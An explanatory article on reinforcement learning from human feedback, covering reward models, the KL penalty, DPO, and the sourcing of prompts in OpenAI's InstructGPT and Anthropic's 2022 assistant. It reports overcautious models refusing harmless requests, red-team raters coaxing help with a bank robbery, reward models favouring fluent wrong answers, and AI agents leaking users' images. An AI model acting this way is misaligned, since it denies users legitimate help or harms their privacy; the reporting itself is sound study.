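# Training language models on human comparisons of answers, without customers' prompts

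## How comparisons of two answers train a model, and where prompts enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt is the text a person gives the model to answer, including any earlier turns of the conversation. Usually, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the better one. The developer gathers thousands of these choices and uses them to make the model produce more answers like those raters pick. In 2022, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both described assistants trained this way.

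Training on comparisons requires prompts. A company with a product on the market can use the prompts its customers type, but these can contain medical questions, unreleased code and business plans, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce a training example nearly word for word (memorisation). Some developers have raters, staff or a model produce prompts instead. What this protects, and how much it reduces quality, depends on where in training the prompts are used.

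### Why raters compare answers instead of scoring them

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and training shifts the program towards actions that get a higher reward. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward. Researchers had trained simple systems on human rankings for years before 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the one that came closer to the goal. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement whose reward would be hard to write by hand.

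Reinforcement learning takes far more trials than any person can watch, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict people's choices and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with the game or simulator.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to text, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). In early experiments they asked people for an absolute score and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores, so they asked raters to choose between answers instead. Scoring is harder because a rater who gives an answer 7 out of 10 needs an idea of what a 7 is that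 stays the same over time and matches other raters' idea of it. A rater choosing between two answers only has to decide which is better.

Judging is also easier than writing, since people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves. Nathan Lambert gives this as one of the core intuitions for why the data works in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. He reports that developers commonly train on relative choices and keep absolute ratings as side information. Some interfaces ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually keep only which answer was chosen for training.

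A comparison shows only which of two answers a rater thought was better, and both may be wrong. Raters also often disagree, so any method that learns from their choices has to treat them as noisy evidence. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed less often with the contractors who did most of the rating, at 38% for judging positive sentiment and 46% for judging summaries.

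### From choices to a score

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old could follow. Answer A uses an analogy with ripples on a pond. Answer B is correct but reads like a physics lecture. The rater picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

A reward model turns many such records into a general scoring rule. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

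P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap brings the prediction closer to certainty. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. Training then needs a measure of how badly each prediction missed, the loss:

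loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, using the natural logarithm. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The training procedure adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the stored comparisons, and a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. Here the push on the gap is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 in the opposite direction if the rater chose B. If 73 of a hundred raters choose A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.0, so yes-or-no choices from many raters produce a graded score.

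The formula assumes that a larger gap between two scores always means fewer dissenting raters. But people make slips even when one answer is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person chose at random. The formula also uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to the sky question leaves each predicted choice the same. Comparisons therefore show which answer to a prompt is better, but not whether the sky question matters more than a question about tax law. That weighting comes from how often each sort of prompt appears in the training set.

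Reducing a judgement to one number also loses detail. A rater weighs accuracy, tone, length and clarity together, but the reward model learns only the overall verdict. *CSPF* (2026), a paper on judging answers that no program can check, points out that a rise in the overall score can hide a decline in one of those qualities.

### Raising the reward, minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the language model itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study that trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit, set out the sequence as three repeatable steps: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, then optimise the language model against it. The starting point is normally a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. The third step runs as a loop:

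1. The model receives a prompt and generates an answer.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The developer's software subtracts a penalty for drift from the starting model.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the model so that answers with a high net reward become more likely.

The penalty exists because the reward model is only an approximation. It learned from answers that the starting model, or a close relative, had produced. Reinforcement learning will find whatever scores well, including strange text on which the reward model is simply wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives this as the reason why RLHF usually includes the penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the net reward is

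r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives it. The logarithm of their ratio, or log-ratio, is zero when the two models are equally likely to give the answer. It grows as the trained model comes to favour an answer that the reference model would rarely give. The log-ratio's average over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty. The developer sets β, which controls how strongly the penalty discourages the trained model from moving away from the reference model.

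Suppose β = 0.1 and there are two possible answers. The first has a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5, so the trained model is about 148 times as likely to produce it as the reference model was. Its net reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. The second has a reward of 1.7 and a log-ratio of 0.5, so its net reward is higher, at 1.7 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.65. A β below about 0.067 would reverse the order, so choosing β means deciding how far to trust the reward model on unfamiliar text.

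According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also keeps some variety in the answers. In their experiments on style, it helped define the task, because raters judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, while the penalty kept it coherent and on topic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic study, found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward would take about four times the divergence.

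The penalty cannot correct raters' mistakes. After 60,000 human judgements, Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models had become what they call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Raters liked the results. They had been told to mark down inaccuracy but had no instruction to do the same for copying, and some seem to have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

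A reward model also goes out of date as the language model changes, and fresh comparisons help with this. In the same experiments on summarising Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained with continually updated comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's texts. For simple matters of style, the updates made no difference, and 5,000 comparisons worked as well as 20,000. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and their assistant every week, a pace that requires a steady supply of prompts as well as raters.

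### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference learning trains the language model on the stored comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the same objective of reward minus KL penalty. For any reward, the ideal model under that objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r as β times the log-ratio, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity takes a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. This leaves the loss from before, with β times the log-ratio in place of the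 score. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the chosen answer's log-ratio to 4 and the rejected answer's to −6, then with β = 0.1 the gap is 1.0, and the prediction is 73% again. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO. However, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if every recorded choice between two answers went the same way, the DPO optimum gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however large β is. Such agreement can easily happen by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all pick A about half the time. The paper's alternative, identity preference optimisation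 (IPO), aims for a fixed, finite gap between the log-ratios, so the model is still pulled towards the reference model.

### Three uses of prompts

Prompts enter this process at three points, and the developer can fill each from a different source.

Collecting comparisons requires a rater to read every prompt and judge the answers to it. As a result, the datasets are fairly small, and raters see any private details in the prompts.

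Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no new human ratings, because the reward model scores the answers. It can therefore run on a much larger scale than the rating. Ziegler and colleagues trained their style models on 5,000 human comparisons and then ran two million rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a prompt and an answer. A developer could pay raters to write the prompts for the comparisons and still use customers' prompts for reinforcement learning, without any person reading them. A company can therefore train on customer data in one stage and not in the other. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts from customers and raters for the comparisons and 31,000 from customers alone for reinforcement learning (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Direct preference learning in its basic form has no reinforcement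 learning stage, so its only training prompts are those in the comparisons.

To test the new model, the developer has it and the old model answer prompts that were not used in training, then asks raters, or another model, which answers are better. These prompts do not affect the trained model's parameters unless the developer reuses them for training. Customers' prompts are the most informative for testing, since the aim is to learn how well the model performs in actual use. Leaving them out of testing is also the easiest omission to overlook, because the results look the same whichever prompts produced them.

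*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, took its reward, its reinforcement learning prompts and its evaluation prompts from three different sources. Its makers collected no new human ratings. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a publicly downloadable reward model, and the prompts for reinforcement learning came from HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic's work of 2022. They used the answers and human choices that came with those prompts only to analyze the dataset. To follow progress, they scored the model's answers to prompts from the public benchmark Arena-Hard v2.

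### Why the mix of prompts matters

The prompt distribution is the mix of topics, tasks, lengths and styles in a set of prompts. A test can mislead if its distribution differs from that of customers' prompts. Suppose a round of training improves a model by 20 points on coding and 5 points on writing. The developer's in-house test set is 80% coding and 20% writing, so the average gain is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. If customers use the product 30% for coding and 70% for writing, their average gain is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points. The test result is almost twice the customers' gain, even if every answer and rating in the test is sound.

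A developer who knows the 30/70 split can correct the average without any customer prompts in the test set. But to learn the split, someone has to look at how people use the product, at least in aggregate. The correction also accounts only for the mix of categories, not for differences within a category. If in-house writing prompts ask for poems and customers want help with complaint letters, the 5 points may be wrong too.

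In theory, the mix of prompts should matter less during training. In the formula behind DPO, the ideal answer to each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, not on the other prompts in the set. Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways. It stops after a limited number of steps, and few of those steps use rare kinds of prompts. All tasks share one set of parameters, so a change that improves one task can harm another. The reward model also has to score answers on subjects that may have been rare in its training comparisons. Training Rufus-Air on unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made its other abilities noticeably worse, most visibly coding. This shows that the choice of prompts can harm skills that the prompts hardly touch, but it is a single case involving public prompts, so it does not establish that customers' prompts would have done better.

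### "Self-generated" prompts and "customer data"

When a company says that it trains on data it generated itself, either people or a language model may have written the prompts. The people may be paid raters or the developer's own staff. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic study, mentions crowdworkers who wrote prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of a model. A language model may write prompts too, perhaps from a few human examples or a list of topics. Both kinds are in-house prompts, and both keep customers' words out of the set, provided that the writer did not work from customers' conversations.

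Prompts written by paid raters and prompts written by models tend to have different weaknesses. Raters who are paid to invent prompts don't need the answers themselves, so they may write shorter, tidier and more general prompts than people who do. A model can write a million prompts cheaply, but it draws on what it has already learned, which may include customer data from an earlier round of training.

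Customer data includes prompts, the answers people receive and the ratings they leave. Many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, offered him two answers side by side. A customer who clicks on one makes the same kind of comparison as a paid rater. Lambert notes that whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to evaluate its models varies by product. A developer can therefore write all its prompts in-house and still train on customers' ratings, or train on customers' prompts but not their ratings.

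Data from customers who consent to its use is still customer data. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the document that Anthropic published with that model, reports that the model's training data included material from users who had opted in. Public collections are harder to classify. Rufus-Air's makers considered taking prompts from a public set of human preferences from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Those visitors were not customers of Rufus-Air's makers, but they asked questions for their own reasons, and the questions may be as personal as anything a customer writes.

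### Human comparisons in 2026

Human choices between answers are now one source of reward among several. When a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, developers prefer to check it with a program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws that the model in training can exploit than a learned reward model. The book reserves learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked this way. Lambert makes the same distinction in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture in his course, where he says preferences are for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better.

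AI feedback can replace human raters more directly. A language model, often given a written list of criteria, reads both answers and picks one, and the rest of the training can go on as before. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF now skip human data altogether and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models, as the makers of Rufus-Air did. A ready-made reward model may still have been trained on human choices that someone else paid for. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models knows the balance between human and AI preferences in their training.

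These companies still use human raters, though. In the document it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic says it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The document does not give the number of comparisons or identify who wrote the prompts. It lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The list does not name users' conversations, but "private datasets" could include them.

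Comparisons have also spread to new kinds of work. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with models that operate a computer on a person's behalf and sometimes have to undo damage. It trained a reward model on people's comparisons of recovery plans, as an alternative to having a language model judge the plans against a list of criteria. The reward model picks the best of several proposed plans while the system is running, so the comparisons guide the choice of action without any reinforcement learning.

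Companies also pay for comparisons to test models. According to Lambert's lecture, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell side-by-side testing to companies. Developers increasingly pay people to do work other than choosing between answers. Lambert writes in his chapter that the main uses of human data today are setting tasks at the limit of what models can do and writing prompts, which determine the mix of topics a model trains on.

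## InstructGPT: training on prompts from customers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT mostly on prompts from customers, though the project began without any. It started from GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, and trained versions in three sizes to follow instructions. OpenAI sold access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers send prompts from their own software. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT the default in the API, announcing the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

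### The first prompts came from raters

GPT-3's customers seldom wrote instructions. Someone who wanted baby names might type a heading and two names, then let the model continue the list. OpenAI needed a model that followed instructions before customers would send it any, so it asked raters to write the first prompts. Ouyang and colleagues describe three kinds of prompts that the raters wrote.

For plain prompts, raters made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples. The instruction might ask for the sentiment of a tweet, and the examples would be tweets marked positive or negative. From K examples, OpenAI could make K training records, each using one example as the question and the other K − 1 as context.

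The third kind of prompt was based on what people on the waiting list for the API had said they wanted to use it for. One rater read a list of these applications and turned them into general tasks, leaving out anything specific to a single applicant. Raters then wrote prompts to fit the tasks. This gave OpenAI some idea of what customers wanted without using their prompts. It still relied on text from outsiders, which at least one person read in full, and the applicants had described only what they expected to do with a model.

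OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on raters' example answers to these prompts, without reinforcement learning. It released the model to API customers as a beta in January 2021.

### Prompts from the Playground

With that model available, customers began to send instructions. OpenAI took its prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could type to a model directly. Every time users switched to an InstructGPT model there, they saw an alert that OpenAI could use their prompts to train future versions. OpenAI left out production traffic, the prompts that customers' finished products sent through the API, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. People using those products would never see the alert.

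This choice means that even InstructGPT's customer prompts were an incomplete sample of real use. People trying out a model may make different requests than people using a finished product. For most of the project, OpenAI also admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks. About 96% of the prompts were in English.

OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took no more than 200 from any one user ID, though an appendix to the paper gives the limit as roughly 200 per organisation. The cap stopped a few heavy users from dominating the data. Most customers were far below it, and the average in the reward model's training set was about five prompts per customer. OpenAI also split the data by customer, so the test prompts came from people whose prompts were not in the training set.

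The last step was to filter out personal information, though no filter catches all of it. According to OpenAI's announcement, human annotators removed it from all prompts before the prompts entered the training set. If so, people read even the prompts for reinforcement learning, a stage that needs no human ratings, and keeping customers' prompts out of the comparisons would not have kept people from reading them.

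### How many prompts came from each source

OpenAI also needed prompts for a stage before the comparisons and reinforcement learning, when raters wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate.

| Training stage | Prompts written by raters | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
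| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The figure of 11,295 overstates how much raters wrote, because OpenAI made several records from each few-shot instruction.

In the demonstration data, rater-written prompts were also longer than customers' prompts, averaging 437 tokens compared with 153, probably because few-shot prompts contain many examples. But their example answers were shorter, averaging 38 tokens compared with 88 for customers' prompts. The raters' prompts therefore gave the model less practice at writing the longer answers that many customers wanted.

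Sensitive subjects were also rarer in the demonstration prompts, most of which raters wrote. Raters marked 0.9% of these prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of the prompts for the reward model. OpenAI used "sensitive" for anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent or political content, so these figures do not measure how much private information the prompts contained. They suggest that raters seldom choose uncomfortable subjects when they invent tasks. A model trained only on their prompts would get little practice at handling such requests.

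### Turning rankings into comparisons

OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, instead of showing them two at a time. A ranking of A, B, C and D, from best to worst, contains six comparisons: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. K answers give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. OpenAI's 33,207 prompts could have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before it discarded ties.

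Ranking therefore gets more information from each prompt, but 36 comparisons from one ranking are less informative than 36 from separate prompts, because they all concern the same request and the same nine answers, with each answer appearing in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. It learned the particular examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, since the reward model had to score each answer only once.

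About 40 contractors did the rating, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI tested whether the reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular people by splitting the raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this for each group. The reward model predicted the choices of raters it had not learned from 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those it had. Random guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the reward model can predict the choices of other raters from the same team, but the test did not measure whether it works on other kinds of prompts.

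### Did customers' prompts make the model better?

The paper's main evidence for training on real prompts is a comparison with models trained on public data. FLAN and T0 are collections of standard research tasks with written instructions. OpenAI trained separate copies of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about a million examples from each collection. On customers' prompts, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

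Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, public datasets concentrate on tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make public datasets as varied as the requests of real users.

Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't show that the prompts had to come from customers. InstructGPT also went through reinforcement learning, which the FLAN and T0 models did not, and it learned from answers that OpenAI's own raters had written or ranked.

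Another result in the paper helps to separate these causes. OpenAI compared each model with a baseline trained only on demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT to this baseline 73.4% of the time, but they preferred the FLAN model to it only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. Raters had written 89% of the baseline's prompts, so a model trained mostly on in-house prompts was already well ahead of FLAN and T0 at answering customers. Its 1,430 customer prompts may have helped, as may the prompts based on waiting-list applications, but a large part of the advantage over public datasets seems to come from having people write varied tasks and good answers, whether or not those people are customers.

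Poor tuning of the rival models is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI chose the versions of FLAN and T0 that scored best on its own reward model, and FLAN's score had levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

The test prompts favoured InstructGPT because they came from the same source as most of its training prompts, though from different customers. They are the right test for a company that wants to please those customers, but a poor guide to how the model does elsewhere. On some public benchmarks, InstructGPT's training made the model worse. On SQuAD v2, a test of reading comprehension, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 and the version after reinforcement learning scored 43.7. In experiments on the smallest model, even 100 times the usual KL penalty failed to restore the lost performance. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning worked better and brought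 the largest model back to 59.9. OpenAI used that mixture for the final InstructGPT.

To test the value of customers' prompts directly, researchers would train two models in the same way, one on prompts from customers and the other on an equal number from raters, and then compare them on new customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report no such experiment. Their results are strong evidence against relying on public research tasks, but much weaker evidence against relying on rater-written prompts.

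### What the customer meant

Customers' prompts have a drawback too, because raters have to guess what the customer wanted. OpenAI told raters to infer the intention as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. One of its sample prompts, which staff wrote to resemble real ones, reads only "start with where".

Raters marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, but that figure includes only the cases where they noticed a problem. If a rater confidently misreads a prompt, nothing marks the comparison as faulty, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers to a question the user didn't ask. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's reading and the user's intention could differ, but they had no way to ask the users.

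Raters who write their own prompts don't have to guess what the prompts mean when they judge the answers. This advantage is lost when one rater writes the prompt and another compares the answers, because the second has to guess what the first meant, as with a customer's prompt. Raters who write prompts also have less at stake than customers. Someone who needs a cover letter will notice that the model has invented a qualification, while a rater who made up the applicant may not care.

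### OpenAI's rules since 2023

OpenAI could not collect InstructGPT's prompts in the same way today. Since 1 March 2023, it has not trained on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in, according to its developer documentation. Neowin's *OpenAI no longer uses API customer data to train its LLMs* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that customers "clearly want us not to train on their data". The rule also covers the Playground, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*, so an alert on the page would no longer be enough.

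An organisation shares its data with OpenAI only if an owner of its account changes a setting. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, some organisations get free use in return, up to a million tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. Sharing can bring in the production traffic that OpenAI left out in 2022, but organisations that share confirm that they have the necessary permissions, which makes them responsible for any consent from the people who use their products. Even when data isn't used for training, OpenAI by default keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

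By contrast, OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Infobae's guide *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones* (November 2026) confirms that the setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business accounts. Opting out applies only to new conversations, and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can still allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, regardless of the setting.

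Outside contractors still read some of these conversations to grade ChatGPT's answers, and they can also see a summary of what the product remembers about the user, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, a Czech account of reporting by 404 Media. An automatic filter first removes personal details, though OpenAI admits that the filter can miss some. Customer data can also leak from storage without a model reproducing it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from its training data to image-hosting sites, all of them images that users had put into ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*.

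OpenAI has also announced an exception to the opt-out. It offers security specialists a service called Daybreak Blue, whose sessions can contain customers' code and unfixed flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI told members it would train on these sessions in personal accounts from 29 November, even for users who had turned training off. Business accounts were exempt. After complaints, OpenAI promised a separate opt-out for Daybreak Blue, but at the time of the report it had not said how this would work or when it would start.

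## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: raters who write the prompts

Anthropic trained its 2022 assistant without customers' prompts. Paid raters talked to the model and chose between its answers during the conversation, so they judged answers to their own requests. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people wanted. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic give one of the fullest public accounts of training on prompts that raters write themselves. Anthropic also published the data as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless".

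### From a conversation to comparisons

A rater began by asking the model for anything it could do in text, such as answering a question, editing a letter or talking through a decision. The model gave two answers, the rater picked one, and the conversation continued from that answer, with a new pair after each message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Raters also marked how strongly they preferred the answer they picked. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally.

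Each comparison has its own prompt, because a prompt includes the earlier turns. Suppose a rater asks for a packing list for a week in Norway and then asks the model to cut it to ten items. The first prompt is just the request. The second contains the request, the list the rater chose and the instruction to shorten it. Calling the prompts "rater-written" is therefore slightly loose, since after the first turn the model wrote much of the text. Prompts from the same conversation also overlap. Before the weekly updates began, Anthropic had collected 140,000 comparisons, but at four per conversation these came from only about 35,000 conversations.

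Anthropic let raters choose their subjects but offered suggestions. Midway through the project, it sent its regular raters a list of ideas over Slack, such as pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, or having the model rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper article. Prompts can therefore include outsiders' text even when no customer was involved. The instructions also covered how the model should respond if a rater described a difficult personal situation. Leaving out customers' prompts protects customers but not raters who type in their own private details, and publishing the data exposes those details more widely than a company's private training set would.

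### Choosing the better answer, or the worse one

Raters did two kinds of task. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to make the model misbehave, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or provoking it into abusive language, and picked the more harmful answer.

The answer a rater chooses becomes part of the next prompt, so helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go on, while red-teaming conversations tend to become more harmful. If one answer refuses to discuss the robbery and the other suggests a quiet branch with no guard, the red-teaming rater picks the second, and the next prompt follows an answer that already helps with the robbery. Anthropic reversed these choices for training, so the refusal counted as the better answer, but the conversation still continued from the worse one. Anthropic set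 the task up this way so that raters could find out how far they could push a model, which was useful for its other research on harm.

A reward model trained on only one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because one trained only on helpful answers will give the tip about the quiet branch the higher score. Training on a mixture of the two largely fixed this. Larger reward models did better than small ones and depended less on the exact proportions.

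The model also learned from this mixture what to avoid without learning what to do instead, because after the first turn of a red-teaming conversation, the data seldom contained a really good reply to a harmful request. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a high score, and it is much easier to learn than giving good advice on thousands of subjects. Earlier in the project, many versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to people who had expressed only mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues would have liked a model that behaves like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

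Anthropic reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It recommends that raters in future work choose the better answer even when they are trying to provoke a bad one. Anthropic had tried something similar early on, but some raters got confused and made mistakes because they had to seek harmful behaviour and then vote against it.

Outside researchers have since raised the same concern. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), which describes itself as the first external audit of a preference dataset, cites 2023 work suggesting that training on these choices can make models refuse harmless requests. But Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to how raters chose answers, which clearer instructions could change without anyone collecting customers' prompts.

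### Three rounds of data

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three rounds, each with better answers for raters to choose between.

| Round | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several | The initial model, with a reward model picking its best attempts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

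The initial model had 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained it to answer each request as it would after a set of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the second round, this model wrote several candidates for each answer, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the base data chose which to show.

The online round lasted about five weeks. Anthropic trained the best assistant it could, had raters compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant. It then repeated the process with the new assistant. "Online" refers to this loop, not to the internet.

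Fresh comparisons keep the reward model from going out of date. The base data contains many choices between a poor answer and a passable one, from which a reward model can learn that an answer should stay on topic and finish the task. But the data has few comparisons between two answers that both do so, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as the assistant improves and more of its answers are like this. Comparisons between the current assistant's answers add the missing examples.

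These choices are harder to predict. The final reward model, trained on all three rounds, correctly predicted raters' choices in 74% of new base comparisons, 70% of new best-of-several comparisons and 67% of new online comparisons.

Another risk of the loop is that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so a single assistant would give raters a narrow range to compare. Anthropic partly addressed this by using several versions at once, taken from different weeks and points in training.

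### Picking raters for their writing

Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest from freelancers on Upwork. Anthropic began by inviting US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "master" qualification. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those whose messages were varied and sophisticated. They did not select raters for the quality of their choices, because they thought people who write well and lead interesting conversations would also judge answers well. By the end, about 30 selected raters did the high-priority tasks, while a larger group mainly did red-teaming.

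The mix of topics in the data therefore depends heavily on what a few dozen people thought to ask. None of the 28 selected raters who answered an anonymous survey was over 54. Anthropic never asked raters to test the model's coding, and most of them probably knew little about programming, so the conversations contain hardly any code.

Bai and colleagues chose the same answer as the raters in only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, which they call poor agreement compared with similar projects. Guessing would give 50%, and with a sample this small the true rate could easily be five points above or below 63%. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the raters' did, perhaps because learning from many people's choices averages out individual mistakes.

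Checking the raters more closely was difficult. Normally a company gives several raters the same item and compares their choices with one another and with an answer its researchers have agreed on. But in open conversation every rater produces different items. Anthropic tried having raters review one another's conversations, and found that those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. It was harder to say which of two answers was better when the conversation was good. Paying or dismissing raters according to agreement would have encouraged easy prompts.

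Raters also missed false statements. The instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", yet raters often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. In one test that researchers wrote by hand, the reward models also gave a much higher score to a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections than to an answer that admitted ignorance.

### A model wrote most of the prompts for reinforcement learning

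For reinforcement learning, Anthropic reused the prompts from its comparisons by removing the two answers from each record. This gave 137,000 prompts from the first two rounds. Anthropic had a large language model write another 369,000 by showing it about ten good requests from raters and letting it continue the list.

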